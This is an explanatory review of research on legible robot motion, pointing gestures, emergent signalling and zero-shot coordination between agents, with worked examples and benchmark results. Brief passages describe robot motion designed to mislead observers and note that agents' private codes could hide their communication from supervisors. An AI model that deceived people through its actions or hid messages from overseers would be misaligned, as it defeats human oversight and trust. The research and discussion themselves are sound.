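Inverse planning reverses ordinary planning by working back from what someone is doing to their goal. The observer judges how sensible the movement so far would be for each possible goal, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how likely each goal is. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed in 2009 that people understand one another's actions this way. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned the idea into a formula that lets a robot predict what people will think it is doing.

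The formula needs a cost function, which measures how much effort a path takes. The simplest measure is length. The observer assumes that people usually take short paths and that longer ones are possible but exponentially less likely. With length as the cost, the formula comes to this:

P(goal, given the movement so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−detour)

The detour for a possible goal is how far out of her way she would have gone if that were her goal. It equals the distance she has travelled, plus the shortest distance from where she is to the goal, minus the shortest distance from where she started to the goal.

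Suppose bottles A and B are each 5 units from her hand, in directions 61° apart, and he thinks she is equally likely to want either. She moves her hand one unit straight towards A, which leaves it 4.0 units from A and 4.6 from B. The detour is 0 for A and 0.6 for B, so the probability that she wants A is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.6), or 0.65.

Subtracting the original distance matters when one goal starts out closer. If B had been only 3 units away and at a right angle to A, she would still be nearer to B after moving towards A (3.2 units against 4.0). An observer who compared only the remaining distances would guess B, although she had moved away from it, whereas the formula gives A a probability of 0.76.

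### Predictable and legible movement

A straight reach eventually reveals the goal, but perhaps too late for him to help. She can reveal it sooner by bending her path away from B. If her first unit of movement is 20° off the straight line to A, on the side away from B, she will be 4.07 units from A and 4.94 from B, and the probability that A is her goal will be 0.70. The whole trip will be only 1.5% longer than a straight reach.

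Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, showed that legibility and predictability, which roboticists had tended to treat as one property, can conflict. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. In Dragan and Srinivasa's comparison with handwriting, people write legibly for others, but their friends would expect a diary to be in their usual scrawl.

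The two scores are:

predictability = exp(−cost of the whole path)

legibility = ∫ P(true goal, given the path up to time t) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

The function f(t) gives more weight to the early part of the movement. A simple choice is T − t, where T is the movement's duration. Legibility is then a weighted average of the probability the observer assigns to the true goal. The table gives approximate legibility for the two reaches, assuming she moves at a steady speed and heads straight for A after the first unit.

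| Distance travelled | Weight | Probability of A, straight | Probability of A, bent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Weighted average | | 0.69 | 0.71 |

The bent reach is slightly more legible, and its predictability is 93% of the straight reach's. Bending further soon stops being worthwhile. The highest probability she can achieve with the first unit is 0.73, which requires a bend of about 50° and makes the trip 8% longer.

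To plan a legible movement, a robot starts with the most predictable path and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the legibility score. Dragan and Srinivasa didn't program the robot to exaggerate, but this calculation produced the kind of exaggeration animators have long used to make movements clear. Exaggeration doesn't help when the target has a neighbour on each side, because bending away from one means bending towards the other. The straight path is then the most legible.

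The same mathematics can produce misleading movements. If she wants A but first moves one unit towards B, he gives B a probability of 0.65, and the detour makes her trip only 12% longer. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the method to deception and gestures. Deception is possible partly because the observer in the model does not consider whether the movement is meant for him and assumes that she is simply going somewhere, a little inefficiently. A legible reach can therefore inform him without ostension, as a customer can inform a waiter by sliding an empty glass to the edge of the table.

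### What observers made of the movements

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction online with 432 people. They made videos in which a dot on a screen, a person, or HERB, a two-armed robot on wheels, reached for one of two nearby objects. For each of the three, one video showed the movement that scored higher for predictability and another showed the movement that scored higher for legibility.

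Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a scale that rewarded early correct answers, they averaged 6.75 for the legible movements and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while random guessing would have earned 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the type of movement explained only about 2% of the variation in scores.

Other participants, who knew the goal, imagined how the character would reach it and then rated how well the video matched what they had imagined. They rated the predictable movements 0.8 points higher than the legible ones on a seven-point scale. The difference was clear for the dot. Dragan and Srinivasa also report it for the person, although the p-value they print is 0.28, which may be a misprint. But people found HERB's legible movement at least as predictable as its direct one.

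To find out why, the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach. Each imagined a different path or gave a different reason for it. One thought HERB's big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight. Another thought a robot would be more careful than a person. A third expected it to move one joint at a time. A fourth thought it would grasp the bottle from above, and the fifth thought it would push against the other object for support.

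A second experiment varied how far the dot could stray from the direct path. As the limit was loosened, legibility rose at first and then levelled off. It didn't fall significantly even for the most exaggerated path, but that was partly because people guessed at the very start. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a path before answering. They were more confident and more often right about a moderately exaggerated path than about the direct or the most exaggerated one. More of them also thought the dot was heading for neither object when they saw the most exaggerated path. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how far a path can stray, because beyond some point the model no longer describes how people reason.

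### When people are not rational in the expected way

Goal inference assumes that the mover is roughly rational and usually takes efficient paths to what she wants. It also assumes that the observer knows which paths are efficient for her and that her goal is among those he is considering. Each assumption can fail separately. HERB's observers disagreed about which paths were efficient for a robot, and the people who watched the most exaggerated path added a goal that wasn't among the options.

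The mover may also be mistaken. If the woman wants the vinegar but thinks it is in bottle B when it is in A, she will reach for B, and the formula will give the wrong bottle a higher and higher probability as her hand gets closer. An observer can guard against small errors by assuming that she is less sensitive to distance. If he halves the effect of a detour, a straight step towards A gives A a probability of 0.57 instead of 0.65. But he then learns less from everything she does, and he still needs a model of her beliefs as well as her goals to discover that she has mixed up the bottles.

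### Showing and doing

People often act so that someone can learn from watching. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people just doing a task with people demonstrating it. It used a Bayesian model in which a teacher chooses actions partly for what a learner will infer from them.

*Showing versus doing* reports two experiments in which people who were teaching changed their behaviour in the ways the model predicted. Their demonstrations also helped ordinary inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which infer a person's goal from her actions. These algorithms treat a demonstration as an ordinary attempt at the task, so the benefit didn't depend on recognising it as teaching. The observers of the legible reaches didn't need to recognise an intention to inform either.

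A learner who does recognise a demonstration can learn more from it. In a later paper, Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe a communicative demonstration as an ordinary action that also carries a message. If both people understand that the actor means to convey something about what she is doing, she can pause, repeat a step or exaggerate it to show which steps are essential. For example, a cook might hold up the spoon before levelling off the salt to show a learner that the amount matters, but without that shared understanding, he might think she was just slow.

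### Games in which only one player knows the goal

An assistance game is a formal model in which a human and a robot share the same payoffs, but only the human knows what those payoffs depend on, so the robot has to find out by watching her. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues introduced the idea in 2016 under the name "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Because the human does better when the robot understands her, she has a reason to choose actions that show what she wants, even if they aren't the quickest way to do her part. A robot that expects this can learn more from what she does.

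Suppose a woman is building either a shelf, which needs screws and brackets, or a table, which needs only screws. A robot is waiting to fetch the right timber and treats the two projects as equally likely. The woman picks up the screws first.

If the robot assumes that she is ignoring it, it reasons that someone building a table would have to start with the screws, while someone building a shelf would do so half the time. When she picks up the screws first, the probability of a table is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or 0.67. But if she wants the robot to know that she is building a shelf, she should pick up the brackets first, because only the shelf needs them. If the robot expects her to do this 90% of the time and she picks up the screws instead, it will put the probability of a table at 1 ÷ (1 + 0.1), or 0.91. The RSA listener reasons in the same way about why a speaker said "green" and not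 "square".

The extra confidence is justified only if she is acting with the robot in mind. If she had forgotten about it, the correct figure would still be 0.67, and the robot would be far too confident when it fetched timber for a table. A robot that wrongly assumes she is not acting with it in mind makes a milder mistake, because it only misses some information.

Real assistance games are much harder to solve than this one. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) point out that finding the best pair of strategies is intractable in general, and that people may not reason as strategically as the theory assumes. The researchers instead choose a model of human behavior in advance. The robot's problem then becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which existing methods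 can solve approximately.

### Combining actions with ambiguous instructions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' system, CLIPS, uses inverse planning to interpret spoken requests. Their main test is a puzzle in which a human wants one of four gems, which are often behind locked doors that open with keys matching the door's colour. An assistant can fetch keys and unlock doors, but isn't told which gem the human wants. The human takes some steps and then says something like "Can you pass me the red key?", though there are three red keys.

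CLIPS works roughly like this:

1. For each gem, it plans what the human and the assistant should both do to get it.
2. It checks how well her steps so far fit each plan.
3. It picks out the important actions coming up in each plan, and uses a language model to judge how likely someone with that plan would be to word a request as she did.
4. It multiplies these probabilities to get an updated belief about which gem she wants.
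5. It chooses the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the gems she might want.

Multiplying the probabilities from two vague clues can identify a person's goal more clearly than either clue alone. Suppose her steps suggest gem 1 or gem 2, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 for the four gems. Her words suggest gem 1 or gem 3, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.1. If the gems were equally likely beforehand, the combined probability of gem 1 is 0.64.

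An assistant that infers a person's goal by reasoning about their joint plan can be misled by its own behaviour. If it has stood still so far and treats this as part of her plan, it will conclude that she wants a gem she can reach without help, and keep standing still. CLIPS avoids this by updating its belief about her goal only on what she does.

In one problem, she asks for one red key but needs two to reach the red gem, and CLIPS brings both. In another, she asks it to unlock a red door when there are two. CLIPS can't determine which gem she wants, so it unlocks the door that leads to two of the likely gems.

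Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared CLIPS with simpler versions of itself, with GPT-4V (the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images), and with 100 people who each judged 15 of the 30 problems. In the table, precision is the share of chosen keys and doors that were correct, and recall is the share of correct keys and doors that were chosen.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Precision | Recall |
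|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

Her actions alone were almost useless, since guessing among four gems would give the true one a probability of 0.25. But adding her actions to her words raised the true gem's probability from 0.55 to 0.74. CLIPS's judgements also correlated with people's average judgements, at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help.

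The puzzles suit CLIPS, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed them, and the list of goals is short enough for the program to check every possibility, which it couldn't do in an ordinary workshop. The tests of how much time CLIPS saved also used a simulated human who followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do.

GPT-4V did barely better than chance at inferring goals, but it gave one answer per problem and saw only the last frame of an animation that people watched in full. Like GPT-4's result in the monster game, this result is mainly of historical interest.

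In a second test, set in a simulated household, the human puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out from the plates that she wants three of each. CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63 across 25 such problems, compared with 0.37 from the instructions alone and 0.25 from the actions alone.

### Robots that point clearly

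Pointing can be legible too. If one bottle stands behind another, a robot can aim its finger exactly at the far one and still leave people unsure which it means. Holladay and Dragan, in *Legible Robot Pointing* (2014), treat the finger as a torch that sends out a spread of rays, with those near the centre counting most. Let R be the weighted share of the rays that hit an object without anything blocking them. The cost of using a pose to indicate that object is:

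cost = (1 − R) + λ × (distance moved from the starting pose)²

Here λ sets how much effort matters, after scaling the distance to the robot's range of movement. A robot that minimises this cost points efficiently. For legibility, it calculates how likely an observer is to think that it means the target:

legibility = exp(−cost for the target) ÷ sum of exp(−cost) over all the objects

The effort is the same whichever object the observer has in mind, so it cancels out and doesn't limit how far the robot will move to make its gesture clear. It may lean around the nearer bottle, or turn its finger slightly away from the other object. Infants who raise an arm to point over a plastic cube are solving a similar problem. The score is better for comparing gestures than for predicting how often people will identify the right object. Since R can't exceed 1, the score for two objects can't exceed 0.73,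 however obvious the gesture.

Holladay and Dragan showed 80 people still images of the robot HERB pointing at one of two objects, with 20 people for each combination of gesture and viewpoint. People identified the target more often when the gesture was legible. Their confidence, scored as negative when they were wrong, also varied less with viewpoint. It differed between the two viewpoints by 0.25 points for the legible gesture and 3.85 for the efficient one.

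Turning the finger away from the other object was less reliable. In side studies with 20 people each, it made the gesture significantly clearer for one target but not for the other, which was already easy to identify from that viewpoint. People also saw only the final pose, so they couldn't use any cues from the arm's movement.

The model leaves out the observer's position, which matters a great deal in pointing. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa note in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods for legible movement assumed an observer who could see everything, and they add the observer's viewpoint to the calculation. In the experiments in *Directing human attention with pointing* (2014), people understood a robot's pointing better when they stood behind it and when the target was near the arm it was using. Their understanding also improved with each round.

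### Pointing at a thing or at a place

A robot that wants someone to move a mug has to point twice, at the mug and at where it should go. In *That and There*, Alikhani, Khalid and colleagues (2020) collected more than 7,000 judgements of animated robot arms making such requests. After each animation, viewers saw a possible result and said whether it was correct, incorrect or ambiguous.

When a single mug stood on the table, viewers accepted it as the target even if the robot pointed well to one side. They were much stricter when the robot pointed to where the mug should go. The difference remained when the researchers removed the words "Put that there", used a different robot or reversed the direction of the move. Another 480 people rated the requests about equally natural however far off the pointing at the mug was.

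Alikhani and colleagues explain both results with one rule. The viewer finds the candidate closest to where the robot's line meets the table and also accepts any other candidate that isn't noticeably farther away. In their scenes, "noticeably" meant about 10 cm. If the line lands 15 cm from one mug and 22 cm from another, the difference is only 7 cm, so the gesture is ambiguous. If the second mug were 40 cm away, the viewer would choose the first. When the robot is indicating a place, every spot on the table is a candidate, including the one where the line lands, so the viewer accepts only places within about 10 cm of that spot.

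This fits the evidence better than a cone of fixed width, which would allow the same error regardless of what else was on the table. Context can also rule out candidates. When a robot pointed to the edge of a stack of blocks, where a new block would fall off, 9 of 30 viewers accepted the edge as correct, while 26 accepted the middle of the top. When viewers were told in the instructions that there was no gravity, 24 of 30 accepted the edge and 12 accepted the middle.

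The viewers watched flat animations, so perspective may have affected their judgements, and the 10 cm figure may not apply to a real table. The robots also had no heads, so viewers could not confuse a robot's line of sight with the line of its arm.

### Learning to point

Designers can also let a machine learn to point by practice. In *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (Deichler, Wang and colleagues, 2025; first published in a journal in 2023), a simulated human figure learned from 52 recordings of one actor pointing at targets in front of him, plus mirror images of those recordings. Half of the figure's reward was for moving like the actor, and half was for lining up its forearm with the target.

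At first, the figure tended to get stuck with its arm half raised. An arm going up looks much like one coming down, and the network that judged whether a movement was realistic couldn't distinguish them. Deichler and colleagues solved this by adding the figure's progress through the gesture to that network's input. They also trained separate networks for targets in different directions.

In virtual reality, 39 people rated how natural the gestures looked, then guessed which of three balls the figure was pointing at. The two wrong balls were 20 to 40 cm from the right one.

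| Source of the gesture | Correct guesses | Naturalness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Full learning system | 95.5% | 3.57 |
| Recording made for the nearest target | 85.6% | 4.01 |
| Simpler version of the learning system | 83.0% | 2.93 |
| Model trained only to reproduce recordings | 45.9% | 2.61 |

The learning system was more accurate than the real recordings partly because each recording showed the actor pointing at a slightly different spot. Its reward may also have helped by training the figure to aim with its forearm, since observers tend to follow the arm. Deichler and colleagues found that the actor never lined up his forearm perfectly, so the figure may have been easier to understand because it didn't point quite as people do.

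The model trained only on recordings sometimes pointed at one position and then drifted to another before lowering its arm. Some people chose the first ball it pointed at, and others chose the last. One participant found the drifting quite human, as if the figure wasn't sure which ball it meant.

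## Do learning agents invent signals that strangers can read?

Agents can develop signals without a gesture to copy or a reward for making one, unlike the virtual figure that learned to point, which had an actor's recordings to copy and a reward for aiming its forearm at the target. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. If two such agents can receive higher rewards by sharing information, and one can observe the other's actions, ordinary movements can become signals.

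### Looking, leading and pushing

Mordatch and Abbeel (2018), in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, put simulated agents on a flat surface with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal made up of an action (such as "go to" or "look at"), a landmark, and the agent that should act. One agent might know that a second agent should go to the green landmark without the second agent knowing it.

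In the main experiments, the agents couldn't see one another but could send abstract symbols, which came to stand for colours, actions and agents. Mordatch and Abbeel then switched off the symbols and varied what the receiver could observe.

| What the receiver could observe | What the signaller learned to do |
|---|---|
| The signaller's position and gaze | Look at the landmark, and the receiver went there |
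| The signaller's position but not its gaze | Go to the landmark itself, to guide the receiver |
| Neither | Push the receiver to the landmark |

Pushing works whatever the receiver believes, so it isn't a signal. The other two strategies depend on the receiver's response. The agents shared a reward for achieving their physical goals. The signaller earned nothing directly for going to a landmark assigned to another agent, but it went because the group earned more when the receiver followed.

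Mordatch and Abbeel trained their agents in a simulation where the computer could calculate how a small change in behaviour would affect the total reward, so the agents did not learn purely by trial and error. To help with the harder tasks that used symbols, they also rewarded agents for correctly predicting one another's goals, which encouraged the agents to make their goals clear.

The experiment provides limited evidence about pointing. Mordatch and Abbeel describe the wordless strategies and give examples, but no success rates. The receiver got the exact location of the other agent's gaze as data, so it didn't have to work out which line to follow, as a person watching an outstretched arm does. A simple rule such as "go where the other one looks" would also be enough, without any grasp of what the signaller knows or intends. Most importantly for this question, every agent ran a copy of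 the same program. The signaller and receiver had in effect trained together, so the experiment can't show whether a stranger would understand either of them.

### Why practice produces private codes

Suppose two robots work in a workshop. One knows whether the job needs a wrench or a hammer, and can raise or lower its arm. The other sees the arm and fetches a tool, and both earn a reward if it is the right one.

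At first, the signaller and receiver act at random. By chance, the signaller may raise its arm slightly more often for the wrench. The receiver then gets slightly more reward for fetching the wrench when the arm goes up, which makes raising the arm a better way to ask for a wrench. Each agent's habit strengthens the other's until a raised arm always means "wrench". In another workshop, the signaller may happen to raise its arm more often for the hammer, and a raised arm will come to mean "hammer".

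Each team now succeeds every time, but the signaller from one team and the receiver from the other always fail together. If half of all teams learn each code, pairs drawn from different teams will succeed half the time on average, no better than guessing.

More signals don't help. Five signals can be matched to five tools in 120 ways, and two teams that each settled on a code at random would agree on one tool in five on average, which is again no better than guessing.

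Researchers call it self-play when an agent trains with the same partner, and cross-play when they test agents from separate training runs together. Zero-shot coordination is success with a partner the agent has never trained with. An engineer can learn almost nothing about zero-shot coordination from a perfect self-play score, because agents that train together get the same score whichever signalling code they learn.

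Private codes are also a problem for people who oversee machines. A supervisor may see that a group of agents has finished its task but not know what they told one another, or whether they communicated about anything else. Mordatch and Abbeel could label their agents' symbols by hand because there were only a few. A code made of short pauses or slight changes of speed would be harder to notice, let alone translate. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) add in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* that rigid conventions can pose safety risks when people can't adapt to them.

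### Training for a partner one hasn't met

A game called Cat & Dog makes the choice between a private code and a safer alternative explicit. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, describe these rules:

- Alice sees a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can quit for 1 point, pay 5 points to remove the wall, or use a light, which she can turn on or leave off for free.
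- If she doesn't quit, Bob sees the light, and also the animal if the wall has gone. He can quit for half a point or guess the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.
- They share all the points.

Partners who have agreed on a code can earn 10 every time by using the light. Strangers do better by removing the wall, which always earns 5. If Bob always guesses, Alice should use the light only if she is at least 75% sure that he shares her code, since 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5.

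Other-play, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, stops agents from relying on a code that could just as easily have been reversed. In this game, it works roughly as follows:

1. The designer lists the ways of relabelling the game that leave it essentially unchanged. Here, "cat" and "dog" could swap places.
2. In each practice game, the program randomly decides whether to swap the labels for one partner.
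3. The agents learn whatever earns the most on average across these games.

A code in which "on" means "cat" now works in half the games and fails in the rest, so it earns 0 on average. Removing the wall still earns 5, because Bob can see the animal whatever its label. Agents from separate training runs should therefore both learn to remove the wall. But the designer has to supply the list of relabellings, which would be hard for a real workshop.

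Off-belief learning, from a 2021 paper by Hu and others, instead changes how an agent interprets what its partner has already done. At the first level, the agent treats its partner's past actions as if the partner had chosen them at random. Bob therefore learns nothing from the light, and quits for half a point. Alice expects Bob to act sensibly from now on, so she removes the wall, which will earn 5 points, compared with 1 for quitting and half a point for using the light.

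At the second level, the agent interprets past actions as if a first-level player had taken them, and each higher level does the same with the level below it. The rational speech act model builds on its literal listener in a similar way. Off-belief learning starts from what an action literally reveals rather than from conventions that happened to arise in training, so separately trained agents should reach similar interpretations.

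Neither method would give the two workshop robots a reliable code, because they have no wall to remove and a raised arm has no literal meaning. They need a difference between the signals that both can recognise. Kalesha Bullard and colleagues used physical effort and unequal frequencies to let embodied agents that had never met agree on gestures.

Suppose raising the arm takes 3 units of energy, lowering it takes 1, and 80% of jobs need the wrench. Using the lowered arm to mean the wrench takes 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 units on average, while the opposite code takes 2.6. Two robots that both look for the code that uses the least energy will agree without having met. If the tools were needed equally often, or the gestures took equal energy, the two codes would use the same amount and the robots would have to guess.

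The robots also need similar bodies, or at least need to know how much effort each gesture takes the other. Even then, ordinary practice may leave a team with the code that takes more effort, because once both robots use it, neither can gain by switching alone.

### Hints in Hanabi

Researchers often test these methods with Hanabi, a card game in which players can see their partners' cards but not their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The players try to build a stack of each colour in order, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend one of eight tokens on a hint. To give a hint, a player names a colour or number and points out every matching card in a partner's hand. Discarding a card recovers a token, and three wrong plays end the game.

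Players have so few hints that they have to use each one to convey more than its literal meaning. If Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is red, he may conclude that he should play it, because she probably wouldn't have used a token on it otherwise. His conclusion depends on a convention about what hints are for, or on an inference about why she gave this one.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much better players do than the literal content of hints would predict. For each card played, they calculated the chance that it wouldn't fit, given only the hints' literal content and the cards the player could see. They then subtracted the actual failure rate to get the gap. In their worked example, hints have narrowed a card to eight equally likely possibilities, three of which would fit, so the literal chance of failure is 5/8. If players fail with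 such cards less often than that, the gap is positive.

In 425 games from an online Hanabi site, people playing with people should have failed 31.4% of the time by this measure, but they failed only 5.3% of the time, a gap of about 26 percentage points. The gap was 16 points for people playing with AI partners in an older dataset, and about zero for pairs of simple rule-based programs.

How often people failed depended heavily on how their AI partner hinted. In the older dataset, people took similar literal risks with all three partners, but they failed 34.4% of the time with the one that didn't take into account the action the person was meant to take, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the two that did. The difference remained when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different partners.

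People seem to have expected too much of their AI partners when they played cards that no hint had picked out. These plays failed 84% of the time, although the literal calculation predicted 72%. In human pairs, such plays failed only 22% of the time, against a prediction of 69%. People may have read a message into the AI's choice not to hint at a card, though the gap alone isn't enough to establish this.

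Fukushima and colleagues also tested five levels of off-belief learning, each playing with a copy of itself.

| Level | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Agents at the first level play almost literally. Those at higher levels play cards that look riskier but fail less often, as expected if they inferred more from each hint. However, the gap doesn't measure how much information the hints convey, and it can be positive without a shared convention, such as when a partner just tends to hint at playable cards.

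### Playing with imitations of people

Dizdarević and colleagues created the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge to test whether such agents can work with people. Testing every new agent with human players would be slow and expensive, so they trained stand-ins, called human proxies, on more than 147,000 games. The proxies first learned to copy people's moves and then improved through self-play, with a penalty for straying too far from human play. Entrants get 3,079 human games to train their agents on, and the agents then play 1,000 games with the proxies. A game scores zero if the players lose all three lives.

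These are the first published results for two players:

| Method | Average score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.0 | 22 |
| Practice with an imitator of people | 19.4 | 20 |
| Other-play | 13.9 | 19 |
| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the players' conventions | 9.9 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, not told | 5.4 | 0 |
| Copying the available human games | 2.1 | 0 |
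| Human proxies together | 22.8 | 23 |

The best entrant used no human games. Other-play's average is well below its median because it often did well but sometimes lost everything. The agent trained to copy people did worst, although it predicted their moves better than the off-belief agent did. An agent trained on only a few games may predict people's usual moves and still make disastrous mistakes in positions it hasn't seen.

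In three-player games, DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, averaged 14.6 when told the conventions, slightly ahead of the other entrants. But it played only 100 games, and the off-belief agent had no three-player version for comparison.

The proxies are also imperfect substitutes for strangers. The two-player versions chose the move a person had made 63% of the time. The proxies learned from people who all followed a published set of Hanabi conventions, though these players mixed and adapted them. A high score therefore shows that an agent can work with imitations of one well-organised community, but not that it could work with somebody who had just learned the rules.

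In an earlier experiment, reported in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents outscored human experts when each played with a range of unfamiliar human partners, but the experts had the advantage when their partners were also experts. Each group played few games, so the comparisons between kinds of partner are uncertain.

### Language models with unfamiliar partners

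Language models are trained on a lot of human writing, which might give strangers a shared starting point. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models at Hanabi, mostly in teams of copies of one model. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points, depending on how much help they had tracking the game, while experienced people usually score about 18 to 23. These teams kept their points when they ran out of lives, so their scores are higher than they would be under the challenge's rules.

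When one copy of Grok 3 Mini joined a team of copies of o4-mini, a weaker player, the mixed team scored between teams made entirely of either model. The result is encouraging because agents trained by self-play usually do much worse with unfamiliar partners, but it covers only one pair of models, both from 2025.

Hayler and colleagues used simpler games to find where coordination fails. In one test, five language models each wrote programs to play both roles in Cat & Dog. The programs averaged 9.75 when the same program played both Alice and Bob, but −0.51 when programs from different models played them. They would have scored 5 by removing the wall.

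Many of the programs matched the animals to the light settings in order, but some put "on" first, while others put "off" first because they treated "off" as 0 and "on" as 1. Strangers can't rely on alphabetical order to agree either, because "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* comes before *Katze* in German.

Models that chose their moves directly made similar mistakes. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then chose "on" for a cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" as the natural signal for a dog. GPT-5.2 did worse when told that its partner was a copy of itself. As Alice, it removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and its copies didn't reliably agree on what the light meant.

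Newer models aren't consistently better. With more time to reason, Claude Opus 5 went from never removing the wall to removing it 74% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol removed it 11% of the time even at its highest setting, less often than the older GPT-5.2. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, removed it over 95% of the time.

Hayler and colleagues largely solved the problem in this game by giving the models a short written rule to reject any signalling code that they could swap for an equivalent one. All 16 pairings of four models then scored 5 in every game, although each pairing played only five games.

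The same rule lowered scores when partners had time to develop a code. In a ten-round version of the game, copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 out of 100 without the rule and 50 with it, because they kept giving up points for certainty. People who play together repeatedly build conventions, and an agent that doesn't loses much of the benefit of having a regular partner. Off-belief learning would have the same weakness, since it treats the partner's earlier signals as random.

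The models had a better basis for coordinating when a signal could resemble what it indicated. In a game called Hint–Guess, one player indicates a card in a partner's hand by showing one of her own, so it makes sense to show a similar card. Models that chose their moves directly did about as well as people and used the same strategies. Programs that the models wrote did poorly because they relied on arbitrary orderings. In a small version of Hanabi, most failures also came from mismatched assumptions. For instance, a receiver might assume that every card a hint picked out was meant to be played, when the hinter had followed no such rule.

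### Learning a gesture that people already use

People in a workshop already point, so a robot that joins them doesn't need to invent a gesture. In *The SocialAI School*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023) argue that AI research has focused mostly on how groups of agents create new conventions, and should also study how an agent can enter an existing culture, as a child does. They built a set of small grid worlds, based on experiments with children, in which a learning agent meets scripted characters. The tasks involve pointing, joint attention and imitation, among other things.

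One set of experiments tests whether reinforcement learning agents can apply what they have learned about pointing in new situations. Suppose an agent earns a reward for opening whichever of two boxes a character points at. It might learn that a point indicates where to act, or only to open the box on the side of the outstretched arm. Both rules work equally well in training, but the narrower one may fail if levers replace the boxes or the character stands somewhere else.

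Kovač and colleagues consider such tests crucial for distinguishing a robust social skill from a shortcut. But their characters follow scripts, so even an agent that passes may only have learned how those characters point. Researchers would need to test it with people to find out whether it could follow a mechanic who points more loosely or changes the gesture after a misunderstanding.

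## How well do current AI models read human pointing and gesture?

A multimodal language model accepts pictures or video along with text, so someone wearing smart glasses can point at a jar on a shelf and ask "What is this?" without describing it. Few of the vast number of images used to train these models show pointing from the pointing person's own viewpoint. Benchmarks (standard tests) published in 2026 suggest that models often answer about the wrong object.

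### Two skills called pointing

AI researchers often use "pointing" to mean that a model takes a photograph and a phrase such as "the handle of the blue mug" and outputs the coordinates of a spot in the picture, which a program can click on or a robot can reach for. In *PointRL*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) credit the model Molmo and its dataset PixMo with showing that models can learn this from a large collection of examples. They also describe PointArena, a benchmark whose instructions involve spatial relations, counting and what objects are for.

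A spot counts as correct if it falls anywhere on the target, and an instruction to point to every cup requires one spot per cup. Su and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with partial credit for near misses. The credit is based on exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance from the spot to the target and σ sets the tolerance, so a spot on the target scores 1 and a spot that misses by 2σ scores 0.14. The model's accuracy on PointArena rose from 56.1% to 65.6% (August 2026).

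People are much better than current models at locating objects from a description. In Qi, Zhao and colleagues' *BEAR* (2026), a benchmark of skills that robots need, five volunteers who answered a sample of the questions located ordinary objects correctly 95.5% of the time. The best open model in the main results, InternVL3-8B, scored 52.7%, and 42.5% when the description relied on spatial relations.

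Understanding where a person is pointing is a different skill from finding something described in words. The phrase "the blue mug" specifies what to look for, but when someone points and says "this", the word could refer to anything in the picture. The model has to find the hand, judge its direction, follow that direction through the room and decide what the person is pointing at. A model can learn to match descriptions to locations from pictures without hands, so it could do very well on PointArena without being able to follow a pointing finger.

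### Three tests of first-person pointing

Three benchmarks from March and April 2026 test the second skill. They have confusingly similar names, and all show the scene from the viewpoint of the person pointing.

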